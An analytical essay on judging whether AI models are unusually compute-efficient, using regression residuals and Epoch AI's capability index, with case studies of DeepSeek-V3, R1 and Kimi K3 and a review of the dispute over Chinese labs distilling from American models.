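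An index is therefore the better baseline for a claim that a lab gets more capability from its compute overall. Separate tests are better for investigating why, because different causes produce different patterns of scores. Practice with multiple choice raises scores in that format but does not change cloze scores. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 helped small Qwen models much more on MATH than on GPQA. On a broad index, either could look like a modest general improvement.

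The most informative test would be one that no developer had prepared for. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark without leaked questions and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

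## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

A model's distance from the baseline is informative only if ordinary models are rarely that far from it. When one team trains every model with the same recipe, as Marin did for Delphi, the scatter is so small that even a compute multiplier of 1.5 would need an explanation. Models from different developers scatter much more widely, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues is the best available measure of that scatter.

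### How far apart ordinary models are

The regression covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

The log-odds are calculated from the MMLU-Pro score after correcting for guessing. There is one adjustment for each of three release periods and one for each of ten major developers, with the remaining developers grouped by the size of their models. The remainder is the individual model's residual.

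The regression accounts for 53% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.53). Training compute contributes 32 percentage points of this, the developer 14, and the release period the rest. The other 47% consists of differences between individual models that these factors don't explain.

The usual formula converts the developer adjustments into compute multipliers. Relative to small developers, the multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen team, 10 for OpenAI and about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage "secret sauce", but they say it may come partly from using teacher models, so a high multiplier doesn't show that a company invented anything. Some estimates are also very imprecise. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 550, probably because its models used so much more compute than the small developers' that comparing them requires extrapolating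 a long way.

The residuals matter more for judging a single model. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. This ratio is adjusted for date and developer, so it compares models that the same company released in the same period. On MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning account for much of the spread.

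If the multipliers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, a 41-fold spread means a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.3. Half of all ordinary models would then have multipliers between 0.4 and 2.7, and one in ten would exceed 6.4. A model "three times more efficient than expected" would therefore be common.

The slope is also uncertain, with a central value of 0.79 and a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 1.17. If a model scores 60% where the line predicts 50%, its multiplier is 10 with a slope of 0.41 and 2.2 with a slope of 1.17. The slope also differs between the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models.

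### A prediction for DeepSeek

The published coefficients make it possible to predict a score. Take a DeepSeek model from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) trained with 4·10²⁴ FLOP, which has a base-10 logarithm of 24.602. The expected log-odds are

−21.10 + 0.789 × 24.602 + 0.692 + 0.282 = −0.715

The third number adjusts for the period and the fourth adjusts for DeepSeek. Log-odds of −0.715 correspond to a score of 33%.

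The 41-fold spread gives a range around this prediction. Converted to log-odds, the spread is 0.789 × log₁₀(41) = 1.27, so if it is symmetrical, 80% of models should fall within 0.64 of the prediction. Even when the compute, date and developer are known, the middle 80% of scores should therefore span 27 percentage points, from 21% to 48%.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because it isn't a reasoning model and Epoch AI is confident in its compute estimate, 3.4·10²⁴ FLOP. The predicted score for that much compute is 32%. V3 scored 73% after correction for guessing, far above the range. Its multiplier would be about 180, which only one ordinary model in several thousand should reach.

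But Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's figure, probably because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. The total is 18 times the active count, so Mertens and colleagues probably used the total where the 6ND rule requires the active parameters, though their paper doesn't say so.

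The table shows V3's prediction and multiplier for both compute figures, using three of the paper's regressions.

| Models in the regression | Predicted score at 3.4·10²⁴ FLOP | Multiplier | Predicted score at 10^25.8 FLOP | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 32% | 180 | 56% | 10 |
| 122 from major developers | 37% | 56 | 64% | 3 |
| The larger half of those 122 | 51% | 130 | 65% | 7 |

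V3 beat the prediction in all six cases, but the multiplier ranges from 3 to 180. At the higher compute figure, V3 is just above the first row's 80% range of 40% to 70%, which would make it a very good model but not an astonishing one.

Neither compute figure gives a clean test. Epoch AI's figure gives V3 the right compute, but the line was probably fitted to data that overstates the compute of V3 and perhaps of other mixture-of-experts models. The same error may explain why DeepSeek's multiplier is the lowest of the ten major developers. Correcting the data and refitting the line would probably raise DeepSeek's multiplier and leave V3 with a smaller residual of its own.

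### Problems in the data behind the spread

Compute figures for closed models are even less certain. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, because they knew of no other source. They list GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8·10²⁶.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues checked it by leaving out the 16 models, which made V3 the best model in the sample. They calculated that extra compute accounted for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between Llama 2-70B and V3. With Epoch AI's compute figure for V3 and the same slope, it would account for only 0.5, so the check supports the conclusion less than it appears to.

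Errors of this kind also inflate the 41-fold spread, so it may overstate how much models really differ. But public claims about efficiency usually rely on similar compute figures with similar errors, so a spread that includes such errors is the right one for judging those claims.

The 809 models aren't independent of one another either. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the entries come from 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version is assigned its base model's token count. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked figures for the compute those models use when answering, so their regression can't be used to judge R1 or most of the models in the 2026 dispute.

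### Choosing a model after seeing its score

People usually check a model's efficiency because they noticed it did unusually well. The best of many ordinary models will look exceptional, so a gap found this way has to be larger to mean anything than one found in a randomly chosen model.

The table uses the standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude and assumes the models are independent. The second column shows how efficient the best model typically appears when none has a real advantage. The third shows the multiplier that the best model would exceed only 5% of the time.

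| Ordinary models considered | Typical multiplier of the best | Exceeded by the best 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 41 |
| 100 | 38 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 280 |

A multiplier above 11 is fairly good evidence that something unusual happened if the model was singled out before its release. But the best of 100 models should have a multiplier of about 38 even if nothing unusual happened. V3's multiplier of 10 in the table above would be ordinary for the best of ten models, while 180 would be surprising even for the best of a hundred.

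These thresholds assume that the residuals follow a bell curve. The real distribution may have more extreme values, which would raise the thresholds, especially for large groups. Fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to have similar residuals, so 100 of them count as fewer than 100 independent attempts.

Using an old baseline also raises the threshold, because the correction for algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% interval for that progress is 2 to 50 times a year, which adds about 0.8 orders of magnitude of uncertainty over 18 months. For a single model chosen in advance, this raises the threshold from a factor of 11 to about 50, even after dividing the gap by the best guess for progress.

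Judging a developer by its next model reduces the selection problem. If DeepSeek's advantage with V3 came from better methods, its later models should also have large residuals, but if it was mostly luck, they should be closer to the line. Repeated large residuals would not identify the cause, because a developer could also repeat its distillation.

### DeepSeek-R1 compared with six other models

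R1 can't be tested on the regression, but Epoch AI's index includes reasoning models. The simplest check is to compare R1 with one other model at a time. R1 is rated 139.3 and used an estimated 4.0·10²⁴ FLOP. The last column of the table gives R1's compute multiplier relative to each other model, assuming that ten times the compute adds 9 points. The ratings come from the December 2025 edition of the index, so some differ slightly from the September 2026 ratings given earlier.

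| Compared with | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | R1's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1·10²⁵ | 125.8 | 170 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5·10²⁶ | 138.7 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3·10²⁵ | 141.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1·10²⁴ | 129.8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8·10²⁴ | 145.3 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9·10²⁴ | 139.6 | 1.1 |

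A commentator could use this table to argue that R1 was 170 times as efficient as a leading American model, equally efficient, or a quarter as efficient as another Chinese model.

The gap between R1 and GPT-4 mostly reflects the 22 months between their releases. Progress of 3 times a year would reduce the multiplier from 170 to 22, and progress of 10 times a year would reduce it to 2.4.

Grok 3 came out a month after R1, so progress over time can't explain the gap between them. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size, so the multiplier of 100 may be due as much to xAI's inefficiency as to DeepSeek's efficiency. GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok 3, had a slightly lower rating and used slightly more compute. Compared with either model, almost any good smaller model looks extraordinary.

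R1's advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much smaller. Its advantage over o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is nearly the same. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4·10²⁵ FLOP, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o with relatively little post-training. o1's rating is 142.3, so R1's multiplier relative to o1 is 4.7. These may be the fairest comparisons because all three are reasoning models released within three months of one another, though the compute figures for the two American models are uncertain.

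The last two rows show how much the multiplier depends on chance. Qwen3-235B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b came out eleven days apart and used almost the same compute, yet R1's multiplier is four times as high against gpt-oss-120b as against the Qwen model. Correcting for about half a year of progress at 3 to 10 times a year gives R1 a multiplier of 0.5 to 0.9 relative to the Qwen model and 2 to 4 relative to gpt-oss-120b.

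### Comparing R1 with its contemporaries as a group

A line fitted to many models is a better baseline than a single model. Epoch AI's table gives ratings and compute for thirteen other models, in versions released between September 2024 and April 2025. They include GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and models from Meta, Microsoft, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. A straight line fitted to these models predicts a rating of 132.1 for R1's compute, and R1's actual rating is about 7 points higher.

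The other models are typically about 4.5 points above or below the line. About one in twelve ordinary models would be as far above it as R1, and R1's gap would have to be more than 10 points to fall outside the 95% range. R1 was a very good model for its compute, but by this measure its result was still plausible given how much its contemporaries varied.

Two of the thirteen models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, were as far above the line as R1. One is American and the other Chinese, but both, like R1, can reason at length before answering. Thirteen models are too few to be sure, but this suggests that reasoning training explains much of R1's residual, as earlier estimates of a roughly tenfold gain would predict.

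Converting the same 7-point gap to a compute multiplier can mislead, because the result depends heavily on the slope used. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap is equivalent to a multiplier of 6. But the line through the thirteen models rises by only 2.5 points, partly because the two largest models did poorly for their compute, and at that slope the multiplier is about 700. It is safer to compare the gap in points with the scatter in points, and then say how unusual the model is.

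### Why Kimi K3 can't be placed yet

Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most disputed model of 2026, has a capability rating but no comparable compute estimate. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, but the number of training tokens is missing. By the 6ND rule, every 10 trillion tokens would require 6.2·10²⁴ FLOP.

K3 would be an ordinary model for its date if it was trained on somewhere between 32 and 74 trillion tokens, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress. This range comes from a comparison with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model that used an estimated 4.2·10²⁴ FLOP and had a rating of 145 in December 2025. K3's rating is about 12 points higher, which would take roughly 23 times as much compute with unchanged methods. But K3 came out eight months after K2 Thinking. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed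 for a given rating by a factor of 10 each year, the requirement falls to about 2·10²⁵ FLOP, or 32 trillion tokens. If the factor is 3, it is about 74 trillion tokens.

Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.55 trillion tokens, so 32 trillion would not be unusual for K3. If Moonshot used far fewer, K3 would score above K2 Thinking's trend. The calculation is rough because it relies on one earlier model and on ratings from two editions of the index.

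Guesses about the model's design can also be wrong. In a discussion of *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, one commenter first estimated that K3 had 65 billion active parameters. The published figure was 60% higher, which raises the estimated compute for any given number of tokens by the same proportion. The commenter also estimated 650 billion active parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, partly from Anthropic's prices. If so, Opus probably used far more training compute than K3, but an efficiency claim based on this estimate would depend mostly on assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins.

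### From a gap to its cause

A positive gap too large to be luck could come from better methods or data, uncounted compute, distillation, or theft of a rival's weights or training secrets. The gap is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. As an invented example, suppose 10% of developers distil from a stronger model, another 10% have unusually good methods, and the remaining 80% do neither. Each advantage multiplies efficiency by five on average, and models scatter around that average as widely as in the study by Mertens and colleagues. The table shows how likely each explanation is for a model with a given multiplier.

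| Model's multiplier | Distillation | Better methods | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 88% |
| 10 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

A multiplier of 10 raises the probability of distillation from 10% to 22%, but the developer still more likely had neither advantage. As the multiplier grows, luck becomes less plausible, but distillation never becomes more likely than better methods, so its probability can't exceed 50%. Someone who initially thought distillation was twice as likely as better methods would still think so after seeing the score.

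The size of a gap could help narrow down its causes if we knew how large a gap each cause could produce. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten on a broad range of tasks. If so, distillation alone is unlikely to explain a reliable multiplier of 100. The gap still wouldn't identify the other cause, and nobody has established similar limits for better methods or hidden compute.

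Epoch AI also points out that a technique can't close a gap between labs if it helps them all equally. It expects labs with less compute to gain most from training on stronger models' outputs. It doubts that they invent better methods faster, because testing ideas takes compute and richer labs can pay more for researchers. Copying published ideas helps both sides. This argument is about which explanation was likely before anyone measured the gap, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for it is limited.

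### The dispute over Chinese models

The evidence for distillation comes mainly from records of how people used the American models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, including over 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these counts.

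If the allegations are true, the amounts of data were large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, compared with about 4 billion in the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were as long on average as MiniMax's, they would come to about 26 billion tokens. This shows that Moonshot could have benefited, but not how much of K3's capability came from Claude.

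Others credit Chinese engineering. After American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, researchers replied that there was no good evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-comparison site Arena, thinks K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones, The Information reports. K3 had just topped Arena's coding leaderboard, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier in the year that scarce compute forced the company to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*).

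A high leaderboard rank doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model can beat its teacher on one test, especially if the student's developer also trains it for that kind of task. But Zhang's account is plausible too, and it would produce the same positive residual.

One proposed efficiency gain may not appear in a compute baseline. The analyst quoted by Osmonbekov credits Chinese labs with a cheaper version of attention, the step in which a model relates each part of a text to the others. The 6ND rule counts only operations that involve the model's parameters, so it omits the operations that compare tokens with one another. Cheaper attention could therefore save a lot of money on long texts without changing a model's compute figure or its residual.

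The two explanations can both be true. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* concludes that distillation from Claude clearly explains some of K3's capabilities, but nowhere near all of them. It attributes many of the gains to K3's larger size and notes that a preliminary rating put the model exactly on the trend over time for Chinese models. By that rating, K3 is about as capable as expected for its date, but its capabilities could still be surprising for the compute used to train it.

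scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress instead. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese labs had improved faster than the American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 didn't think this was a good way to date the start of large-scale distillation, and listed several other explanations. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, and the index may test skills that labs can readily train for. The comparison also looked at only the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, whose risky bets had paid off, so some of the difference may come from picking them after the fact.

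SCSP's report strongly supports action against distillation, but it acknowledges the same limit: "Benchmark data alone cannot separate indigenous progress from gains due to distillation." In its chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 index points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Distillation could have narrowed the gap, but so could the rapid spread of reasoning training. The later widening could reflect stronger American models as easily as less successful copying.
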